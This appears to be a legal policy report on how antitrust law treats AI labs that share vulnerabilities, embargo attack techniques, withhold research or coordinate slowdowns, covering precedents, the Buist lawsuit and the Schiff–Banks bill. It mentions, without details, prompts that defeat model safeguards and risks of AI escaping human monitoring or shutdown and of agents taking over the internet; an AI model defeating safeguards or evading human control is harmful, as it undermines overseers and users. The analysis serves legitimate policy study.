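Executives' public remarks can help a plaintiff prove an agreement. The customers in *Twombly* quoted a phone company's chief executive, who had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might make "a quick dollar" but that didn't make it right. The Supreme Court wasn't persuaded, partly because he had also said the business wouldn't be sustainable. A statement carries more legal risk when it makes one company's conduct depend on another's. Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same comes close to an offer. If a rival publicly accepted and both then slowed down, a plaintiff could point to an offer, an acceptance and matching conduct.

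The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. The agency has used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition, against such invitations. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a competitor how the two could end a price war. ITIF cites a court ruling that, without an agreement, the FTC needs some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason.

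A lab can safely describe and explain its own publication policy. Labs can also jointly ask the government to restrict publication, because the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. They take more risk when they publicly discuss what they would do if their rivals did the same. Chatbot subscribers have sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

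### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court uses. Under the per se rule, judges condemn certain kinds of agreement without hearing any justification. The main ones are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The case usually goes as follows:

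1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, either directly or by showing that the companies had enough market power to do so.
2. The companies show that the agreement also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

Courts sometimes take a "quick look" instead, skipping the detailed market analysis when the harm is obvious but still hearing the companies' justification.

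Felstead thinks a court could treat an agreement to pause development as a limit on output, and so condemn it per se. Labs that only agree to withhold research can still build, improve and sell whatever they like, so their agreement looks less like a limit on output. Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements. A court would therefore probably judge a publishing agreement under the rule of reason or a quick look, though no court has ruled on an agreement between AI labs to withhold research.

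If an agreement avoids the per se rule, judges assess it under the rule of reason, weighing only benefits to competition, such as lower costs, better products or more choice. A lower risk of catastrophe isn't obviously one of these benefits, so safety isn't necessarily a defence.

### Two Supreme Court cases about safety and secrecy

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code stopped engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap work that endangered the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

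The trial judge had condemned the rule without deciding whether price competition made buildings less safe, and the Supreme Court agreed that he didn't need to. This suggests that labs couldn't save an agreement just by proving that the danger was real. But the engineers' rule was also very broad, covering simple projects as well as complicated ones, and expert clients as well as novices. The Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, and left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

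The Court also rejected the society's free-speech objection and upheld an order that barred it from issuing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. A lab has a strong free-speech claim to decide for itself what to publish, but that claim probably wouldn't protect an agreement with its rivals.

The closest precedent on withholding information is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted patients' X-rays to check whether cheaper treatment would be adequate. A group of fewer than 100 dentists agreed not to send them. It included nearly all the dental specialists around one Indiana town and about two thirds of the dentists around another, so insurers there had to check in more expensive ways or give up.

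The Court declined to use the per se rule, which it said courts had mostly limited to boycotts in which powerful firms pressure suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. But the dentists lost easily under the rule of reason, because they had agreed to withhold something their customers wanted and could point to no benefit to competition. The FTC didn't have to show that patients had paid more, because a joint effort to withhold information that buyers use to judge a purchase was sufficiently likely to disrupt the market.

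The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would refuse to pay for necessary treatment. The Court replied that competitors can't withhold information on the theory that customers will use it to make unwise or dangerous choices, and that the dentists had produced too little evidence of harm. It also quoted a speech by someone who later helped found the group, who had said that "the name of the game is money". Emails in which lab executives discussed how an embargo would slow a competitor could be just as damaging.

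The dentists also claimed that letting insurers evaluate X-rays in this way was against Indiana's policy. The Court answered that private collusion that follows a state's policy is immune only when the state actively supervises it. Approval from federal officials doesn't automatically protect companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said officials had known of and tolerated their scheme to support petrol prices. If the National Security Agency asked two labs to keep a weakness secret, the request would be good evidence that the labs had a reason other than profit, but it wouldn't by itself give them immunity.

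### The carmakers' smog agreement

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over equipment for reducing smog. The companies had been cooperating on the problem since the 1950s and licensed their patents on pollution controls to one another without charge. The government alleged that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing, by agreeing to install new controls only on dates they all accepted and to limit publicity about their research.

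The carmakers settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. In the consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce, they promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls. Because the case never went to trial, the decree doesn't establish what the law requires. But the case illustrates how companies that cooperate on a public danger can end up doing less to solve it. A carmaker that had to share its best device and wait for its rivals before installing it had little to gain from inventing one. AI labs that shared every safety method and agreed when to announce them could likewise have less reason to develop new ones.

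### European law

Labs that sell in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that competitors could engage in one by exchanging sensitive information at a single meeting.

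Article 101 also has an exception that Section 1 lacks. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Labs might argue that an embargo meets these conditions because customers get repaired models before attackers learn of the flaw. An indefinite ban on publishing training methods would be much harder to defend as promoting technical progress.

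In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for limiting competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014, they and Daimler had held technical meetings about a system that injects a liquid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides. The three companies agreed on sizes for the AdBlue tanks and shared estimates of how much liquid cars would use. The Commission found that this removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

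It was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development, so the Commission reduced the fines by 20%. It also told the companies that parts of their cooperation raised no concern, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and joint work on dosing software. This offers labs some comfort, because the Commission objected to competitors agreeing how good their solutions would be, not to engineers solving a shared technical problem.

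### Sharing a vulnerability

Suppose a lab discovers that a kind of prompt defeats the safeguards on its own model and on two rivals' models. It tells both rivals how the attack works and how to block it. If the three have promised to share such findings, they have an agreement, but it helps each of them improve its product and doesn't commit any of them to charge more, release less or keep quiet.

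US officials have approved of similar sharing before. In 2000 the Justice Department said it wouldn't challenge a plan by energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. In 2014 the department and the FTC said more generally that sharing such information was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition", in a statement quoted in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). They pointed out that the information is usually very technical, unlike prices or business plans.

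Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats and defences for cybersecurity purposes. Lawyers disagree about how far this covers AI. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) sees some merit in the view that the act already covers relevant research shared between labs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that it covers traditional cybersecurity but not the newer AI risks. A prompt that lets an attacker steal a customer's data seems much closer to the act's subject than one that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen. Congress set the act to expire in 2025 and then extended it for short periods, so a lab would need to check that it was still in force.

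The labs could still face antitrust claims over who receives the information. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let more than 40 organisations use its unreleased Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Madhavi Singh argued in the University of Chicago's ProMarket that members could secure their products before competitors outside the group could, and that a court might see this as a group boycott, which could be illegal per se. After the dentists' case, a court would probably hesitate to apply the per se rule to a group formed to repair software. But her objection is a good reason to warn every developer whose software has the same flaw, including those outside the group.

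### A 90-day embargo on an attack technique

Suppose five labs agree not to publish any general method for removing models' safeguards until 90 days after all five have received it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. But Google sets that deadline itself, whereas the five labs would be promising one another not to publish.

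The 90-day embargo could harm competition because customers want to know which models are easy to attack. A bank choosing a model during that time might pick the weakest one, and a lab with better safeguards couldn't use the finding to advertise them. A plaintiff would compare the labs to the dentists, who also withheld information that buyers wanted.

The labs' best reply is that they fear what attackers would do with the information, whereas the dentists feared what their own customers would do with it. The embargo also gives customers a better product in the end. This argument fits the rule of reason much better than a claim that competition itself is dangerous, and I expect it to have a fair chance. But no court has decided whether it is good enough.

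The plaintiff would then look for a less restrictive way to get the same benefit. The labs could answer most such arguments by adopting a few terms from the start:

- The embargo covers only the details of the attack, so any lab can still warn its customers that a flaw exists and say whether its own model has it.
- It ends as soon as the affected developers have fixed the flaw, and after 90 days in any case.
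- No lab has to delay a repair or a product until the others are ready.

The last term matters most, since both groups of carmakers got into trouble for agreeing on how fast or how well each would clean up exhaust. The labs would also need evidence that repairs take about 90 days. If developers can usually block such attacks within two weeks, the other eleven weeks mostly protect the labs from embarrassment.

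### An agreement to stop publishing training methods

The riskiest of the three is an agreement to stop publishing training methods. The five labs might make one because they think such methods help reckless developers build dangerous models. The agreement would have no natural end date, because there is no flaw to repair. It would also slow down the startups and open developers that compete with the five, which would make the safety reason look like an excuse.

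The labs could argue that customers don't buy papers about training, and that companies normally have no duty to teach their competitors. Both points are reasonable, and they distinguish this agreement from the dentists' refusal to send X-rays. But a plaintiff could argue that a shared ban on publishing reduces other kinds of competition, such as competition to develop new methods. ITIF notes that the agencies' former guidelines described innovation markets as well as markets for goods.

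Labs also compete for staff, partly by offering researchers the freedom to publish. If all five withdrew that freedom together, researchers might argue that their employers had agreed on worse working conditions. ITIF thinks harm to workers alone shouldn't count in antitrust cases, but the agencies have treated it as a serious violation when employers agree to fix pay or not to hire one another's staff. Nobody has tested whether the freedom to publish is enough like pay for the same reasoning to apply.

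The labs would gain very little from taking this risk, since each can lawfully keep its most valuable training methods secret on its own. An agreement would mainly bind a lab that wanted to publish, and publishing is the kind of competition antitrust law exists to protect.

Sharing the vulnerability is the safest of the three, because it improves the labs' products and leaves each lab free to compete and publish. The embargo is defensible if it is short and narrow.

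### Asking for approval in advance

Labs have four main ways to find out what antitrust officials think before a lawsuit, and each offers a different amount of protection.

| Route | What labs get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement | Doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs |
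| FTC advisory opinion | Similar advice from the FTC | The FTC can withdraw it, and others can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason instead of the per se rule, and lower damages | Excludes many agreements to restrict what companies share or sell |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims, including private ones | The government has to sponsor and supervise it |

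Business review letters and advisory opinions often take months, according to Just Security, which is too slow for a 90-day embargo on a newly discovered technique. But in March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within a week of getting the information they needed, and the Justice Department then cleared several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicine, according to Singh. Labs could also ask for approval of a standing procedure before anyone has found a technique to embargo. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer, so asking about a general procedure would avoid alerting attackers to a particular technique.

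The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures by limiting antitrust damages. Customers harmed by a venture can normally recover three times their losses, but only the losses themselves if the companies notified the antitrust agencies of the venture in time. The act would suit labs that sign a contract to build safety tests together. According to Just Security, it will seldom help with urgent problems, because researchers who need to warn a rival immediately don't have time for a formal contract.

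It would also do little for labs that want to withhold research. The act lets a joint venture keep its own results secret, but it generally doesn't cover an agreement to restrict the sharing of inventions the members made outside the venture. If five labs developed a test together, they could agree not to publish it, but they couldn't use the venture to justify an agreement to stop publishing training methods each had developed separately.

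The Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection. Section 708 lets the government bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials then attend the meetings, the companies keep records, and the antitrust agencies monitor the agreement. Companies that stay within the agreement have a defence if someone sues them. The government has used such agreements for shipping and, from 2020, for medical supplies.

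Such an agreement could suit a case like the 2026 cryptography discoveries, where officials already wanted the labs to stay quiet and the danger to national defence was clear. It would also create a better record than an informal request from the National Security Agency. It would work poorly for labs that want to act without the government, or for a finding that embarrasses the officials who supervise the agreement.

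### The missing guidelines

From 2000 until December 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally wouldn't challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, unless it was the kind courts condemn automatically. For joint research, the test was instead whether at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it.

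The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would almost certainly have failed the 20% test. They might have passed the research test if the agencies had counted Chinese labs as comparable competitors. But neither test would have protected an agreement to withhold papers the labs had written separately. The guidelines were useful mainly for explaining how officials would think.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and did not replace them. According to ITIF, their reasons included newer court decisions, the fact that some safe harbours had no basis in the antitrust statutes, and the guidelines' failure to address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented as an FTC commissioner and is now the agency's chairman, has said the decision left "millions of businesses in the dark", according to the FTC.

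On February 23, 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into what new guidance should cover, and took comments until April 24. They asked about information sharing and new technologies, among other subjects. Several organisations, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, urged the agencies to address AI security. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

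Officials have given labs mixed signals. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team monitored information sharing between AI companies but was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official later said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem. Neither remark gives much guidance to a company lawyer who has to approve an embargo now.

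### Whether uncertainty is the real obstacle

Felstead mainly argues that labs may avoid useful cooperation even when they would win in court. A lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what federal officials think. He expects most safety collaborations to survive under the rule of reason, but thinks a cautious company may not want to be the first to test that in court.

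Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that antitrust law had made its members take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it. A Just Security article reports that employees of leading labs often say in private that company lawyers block cooperation because of antitrust law. People who helped shape the Schiff–Banks bill on AI security cooperation wrote the article, so they have a stake in the answer, but Meserole's testimony is public and specific.

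Other lawyers think existing law leaves labs enough room. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can do more together than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about the question in November. Most opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick business review letters. One wrote that "general rule of reason analysis can handle the current need for legitimate cooperation". Another wanted guidance because they doubted that agencies could weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case. The panel is only a rough guide to what antitrust lawyers think, because the Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and quoted them without names or numbers.

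The labs' conduct gives each side some support. All six members of the Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, so uncertainty didn't stop them from sharing vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well, and labs can blame antitrust law for caution they would have shown anyway.

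The disagreement is smaller than it looks when applied to particular agreements. Current law is probably clear enough for labs to share vulnerabilities, and an official statement like the one from 2014 would settle most remaining doubts. It is also clear enough for labs to see the legal risk in agreeing to a general ban on publishing training methods. Felstead's argument is strongest for the short embargo, which has a good justification that no court has considered. Agency guidance would help there, though it wouldn't stop a customer or a state from suing.

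## The dispute over an antitrust exemption

An antitrust exemption is a law that shields specified cooperation between competitors from antitrust liability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a limited exemption in September 2026. Within a week, customers had sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. The dispute has mostly been about slowing development, and only some of the arguments also apply to restricting what labs publish.

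### Amodei's request and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He warned that some useful coordination between labs was "legally challenging, and will require government support". He wanted the government to mediate talks between labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

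A waiver for conversations would cover much less than the plan requires. It might not protect an agreement the labs then reached on how fast to train new models. Federal officials can also promise only that they won't sue, so customers and states still could.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (as Grok's developer was then called) publicly backed the essay the same day. Two days later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start work. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that on September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

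Amodei and Altman may disagree less than these statements suggest. Amodei was asking about limits on the pace of development, which carry a serious antitrust risk. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, and labs can lawfully do much of that today. Lehane cited airlines as a precedent. American airlines share safety data largely through a programme that the aviation regulator helps run, so the comparison better supports government-convened talks than private ones.

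The administration was unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Attorney General Todd Blanche didn't want to prejudge the question, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). President Trump called the fears about AI a hoax. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by October the administration was describing the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the labs wanted to protect themselves from competitors.

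### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and are asking for triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement.

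Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. In their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that their going ahead without one shows intent.

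The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies made up the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if the companies controlled safety through self-serving private agreements. The plaintiffs don't need to dispute the danger, because the Supreme Court refused in the engineers' case to let competitors defend a restraint by arguing that competition was unsafe. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, which is sensible because the law generally protects joint lobbying.

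The weakest part of the case is probably the alleged agreement, because praising a rival's proposal isn't a promise to follow it. Amodei's essay proposed embedded evaluators to check compliance, but it left the labs to work out limits on the pace of progress together, and said that some of this coordination would require government support. Lehane confirmed work on safety, which could mean sharing test results rather than slowing down. He also named only Anthropic and Google, so his remarks are weak evidence against SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs can reply that an illegal agreement needn't be detailed, and that they have more evidence than the parallel conduct that was not enough in *Twombly*.

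The request for a waiver is also ambiguous evidence. A company may ask permission because it knows its plan is illegal, or because the law is unclear and it wants to avoid breaking it. If courts treated every such request as an admission of illegality, careful companies would stop asking.

Proving a loss would also be hard. If a slowdown made a $20-a-month subscription 5% less valuable for ten months, each customer would lose $10. For ten million subscribers, tripled damages would come to $300 million, which helps explain why company lawyers worry. But the plaintiffs would first have to show that any of the companies slowed down. To justify the 5%, they would then have to compare today's models with models that nobody built.

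By early December no ruling in the case had been reported. Even if the suit fails, it shows how a plaintiff could attack an agreement to withhold research. Anthropic and OpenAI announced together on December 5 that they wouldn't publish their cryptography methods, and a plaintiff could quote that statement just as the *Buist* plaintiffs quoted Amodei's essay. But subscribers would struggle to show a loss, because they pay for a model, not papers. A startup that would have used the research, or a business that bought a model with a concealed weakness, might have a better claim.

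### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

Congress had a proposal for an exemption before Amodei asked for a waiver. On July 23 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced S. 5105, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would protect two kinds of cooperation, sharing information and agreeing to delay or limit AI, but only when companies are dealing with one of six risks:

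- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
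- AI improves itself, or helps people improve AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four.
- Someone can get unauthorised access to AI, for instance by copying its weights, and this either creates a substantial risk of one of the other five or benefits one of the four countries.

These categories are broad, but they leave out many findings that could embarrass a lab. If several labs learned that their chatbots made lonely users more dependent, the bill wouldn't exempt an agreement between them to withhold that finding.

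The first exemption would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so two labs could probably test each other's unreleased models. Companies would have to act in good faith and "for the exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve other ends. A company that receives information would have to use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. It wouldn't have to tell the government about the exchange.

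The second exemption covers agreements to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. Before acting, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for an answer. General support for a slowdown, like the September statements, wouldn't qualify without such a notice.

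The government would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to seek an injunction. Secrecy would let labs describe a dangerous technique without alerting attackers, but it would also stop customers and outside researchers from learning that the labs had made an agreement.

Both of the bill's exemptions are affirmative defences, which offer less protection than the word "exemption" suggests. A company could still be sued, and would then have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Plaintiffs normally have to prove their case, so this reverses the burden on the most disputed issue. A lab might also spend years handing over documents before a court accepted its defence.

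The bill also has a gap that its sponsors' summary omits. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation among the conduct that would stay illegal. In the bill's text, that list applies only to the exemption for sharing information. Labs that agreed to delay or limit AI would still need to meet the exclusive-purpose test, which should rule out open price-fixing. But if one lab agreed to stop developing models for biology while another stopped developing them for cybersecurity, the agreement might reduce a covered risk and also divide the market between them.

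The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that breaks antitrust law. The companies would lose their protection from an injunction if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their actions would probably increase covered risks overall. Under the second test, a court could order five labs to stop withholding a warning that hospitals needed to protect their systems, even if all five had acted in good faith.

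### Whether the bill covers publication

Publication isn't on the list of things companies may jointly delay or limit. The sponsors were thinking mainly about models. In July, Senator Adam Schiff's office described the second exemption as "delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk AI models" (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

On a narrow reading, the exemption does not protect an agreement to withhold papers. Congress would have named seven activities and left this one out, and American courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly. Each of the seven also refers to artificial intelligence itself. "Release" would then mean releasing a model, and perhaps its weights or code, but not a paper about how the lab trained it. The cryptography methods that the labs withheld fit even less well, because they were mathematics that an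 AI had found.

A lab could argue for a broader reading based on the word "development", because the bill doesn't limit the exemption to the development of the companies' own AI. The first covered risk mentions AI that a hostile country has trained or developed. On this reading, labs that withhold a paper so that a reckless developer can't use its training method are limiting the development of dangerous AI.

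The narrow reading seems more likely to win, and even the broader one would give labs little help where they most wanted it. A ban on publishing training methods fits the word "development" best, but it protects the labs' commercial lead, so they would struggle to show that any other purpose was insubstantial. An embargo on a technique for removing safeguards has a much better purpose but fits the list badly, because it would limit what attackers know and only indirectly how they use AI.

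The information-sharing exemption could still cover much of such an embargo. Suppose one lab finds a technique and shares it with four others, who promise not to publish it. Their promise helps confine the information to security work, as the bill requires, and a court could easily treat it as part of the exchange. The discovering lab's promise not to publish is harder to bring under the exemption, since nobody gave that lab the information. It could avoid the problem by deciding alone to delay publication.

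Congress could settle the question by adding publication to the list. A general right to withhold research together would let labs hide evidence that all their safeguards were weak, so the exemption would need limits. It could cover only the details of a dangerous technique, for a fixed time, and leave every lab free to warn the public.

### How far to trust the labs

Supporters of the bill think labs avoid useful cooperation because the law is unclear. Tim Schnabel, president of the Law Reform Institute and co-author of the Just Security article on antitrust uncertainty, called for targeted protection with safeguards against misuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made an argument more persuasive to people who distrust the companies. He said that once labs can legally coordinate on threats, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". An exemption would therefore expose any lab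 that is using antitrust law as an excuse.

The bill's endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and an association that shares security information among hospitals. Google was the only frontier lab on the list the sponsors published in July.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". They still accept some discussion between the companies, and suggest how to structure safety talks until Washington shows real leadership. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI startup Cohere, called the proposed arrangement "a cartel by another name". Gomez has an interest in the outcome because Cohere competes with the labs, but startups are also among the companies that a cartel would hurt.

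In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure the labs, but this is what critics fear, that the leaders would keep their positions while everyone slowed down.

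The suspicion is more justified when labs agree to withhold research than when they agree to slow down, because a pause lets followers catch up while withholding training methods holds them back. Ferguson complained that the companies wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, and an exemption for withholding training methods would come much closer to providing such barriers than an exemption for pausing.

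The labs' motives matter less when an agreement works against their interests or an outsider can check what it does. Telling a rival about a vulnerability helps it repair its product, so a cartel would have little reason to do it. Amodei also has a reason to want a narrow exemption, since a broad agreement to publish less would make it harder for Anthropic to improve the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic hopes to do this partly because other companies can adopt safety innovations "once published".

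### Guidance or an exemption

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled antitrust experts, most of whom preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies to an exemption. The Chamber asked about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, not about publishing. Respondents could answer either that existing principles were enough or that an exemption or guidance was needed.

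Their reasons had little to do with AI. One wrote that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought Congress would probably produce an incoherent one-size-fits-all rule. A third worried that new technology would make a statute obsolete, while guidance would be easier to amend or withdraw. At least one respondent would accept either an exemption or guidance, but thought explicit coordination needed one of them to avoid "a slippery slope".

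Guidance is easy to withdraw, which is also a weakness. The agencies dropped their general guidelines without replacing them. A former FTC general counsel, writing for the Mercatus Center, welcomed the agencies' inquiry into new guidelines as timely. But guidance wouldn't have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs, who are private citizens. The bill would at least give a company a defence against them.

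The two sides also disagree about how harmful delay would be. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet. Anyone who shares that view can't wait long for the agencies to write guidance or for courts to settle a few test cases, while people who think the danger is more distant will worry more about an exemption that outlasts its original purpose.

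For research, the risk of waiting depends on how soon others will make the same discovery. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that someone outside the agreement finds and publishes a dangerous technique. If labs wait twelve weeks for the Justice Department to review an embargo, the chance that the technique is published before they have an answer is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the department answers within a week, as it promised to do for COVID-19 projects, the chance is 5%. Faster reviews would therefore remove most of this risk without an exemption, and approving a general procedure in advance could remove nearly all of it.

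Legislation may take much longer than a letter. Senators tried to attach the exemption to annual defence legislation, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the exemption had been added, but the report, republished by Claims Journal, described the odds of any AI proposal passing that year as slim.

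The sponsors based the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which is itself at risk of expiring. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap measure kept that act's protections in force only until December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend them through 2035. If Congress lets a well-supported law come this close to expiring, labs can't count on a new exemption lasting as long as they need to keep a secret.

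### A legal requirement instead

The Schiff–Banks bill would let labs decide what to restrict, as long as they notified the government before limiting AI together. Agency guidance would leave more of the decision to officials and judges. Some people would rather have Congress decide and require every lab to comply.

A legal requirement avoids much of the antitrust problem. If a statute orders each lab to wait 60 days before releasing a certain kind of model, the labs will act alike because the law requires it, not because they agreed to. The problem returns if Congress leaves the details to an industry body, because rivals would then be setting the limits themselves.

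One of the Chamber's experts favoured this approach, arguing that the major developers had proved that their incentives didn't lead them to prevent the risks. Amodei has moved towards it too. In November he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. His September essay had already asked governments to require embedded evaluators, so his position has changed less than it may seem. OpenAI also supported a House bill under which independent organisations would audit the leading labs.

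Unlike an exemption, a requirement would also bind American labs that don't want to join an agreement, but it would do little to constrain a lab in China.

A legal requirement works much better for models than for papers. A law that forbids a lab to publish its own research restrains speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. The Justice Department saw this problem in 1978, when it considered using export controls against academic cryptographers. The government might be able to defend a short ban on the details of a working attack, but a ban on publishing training methods would probably fail. A voluntary agreement mostly avoids this problem because the labs choose not to publish, although courts could still object if officials had threatened the labs.

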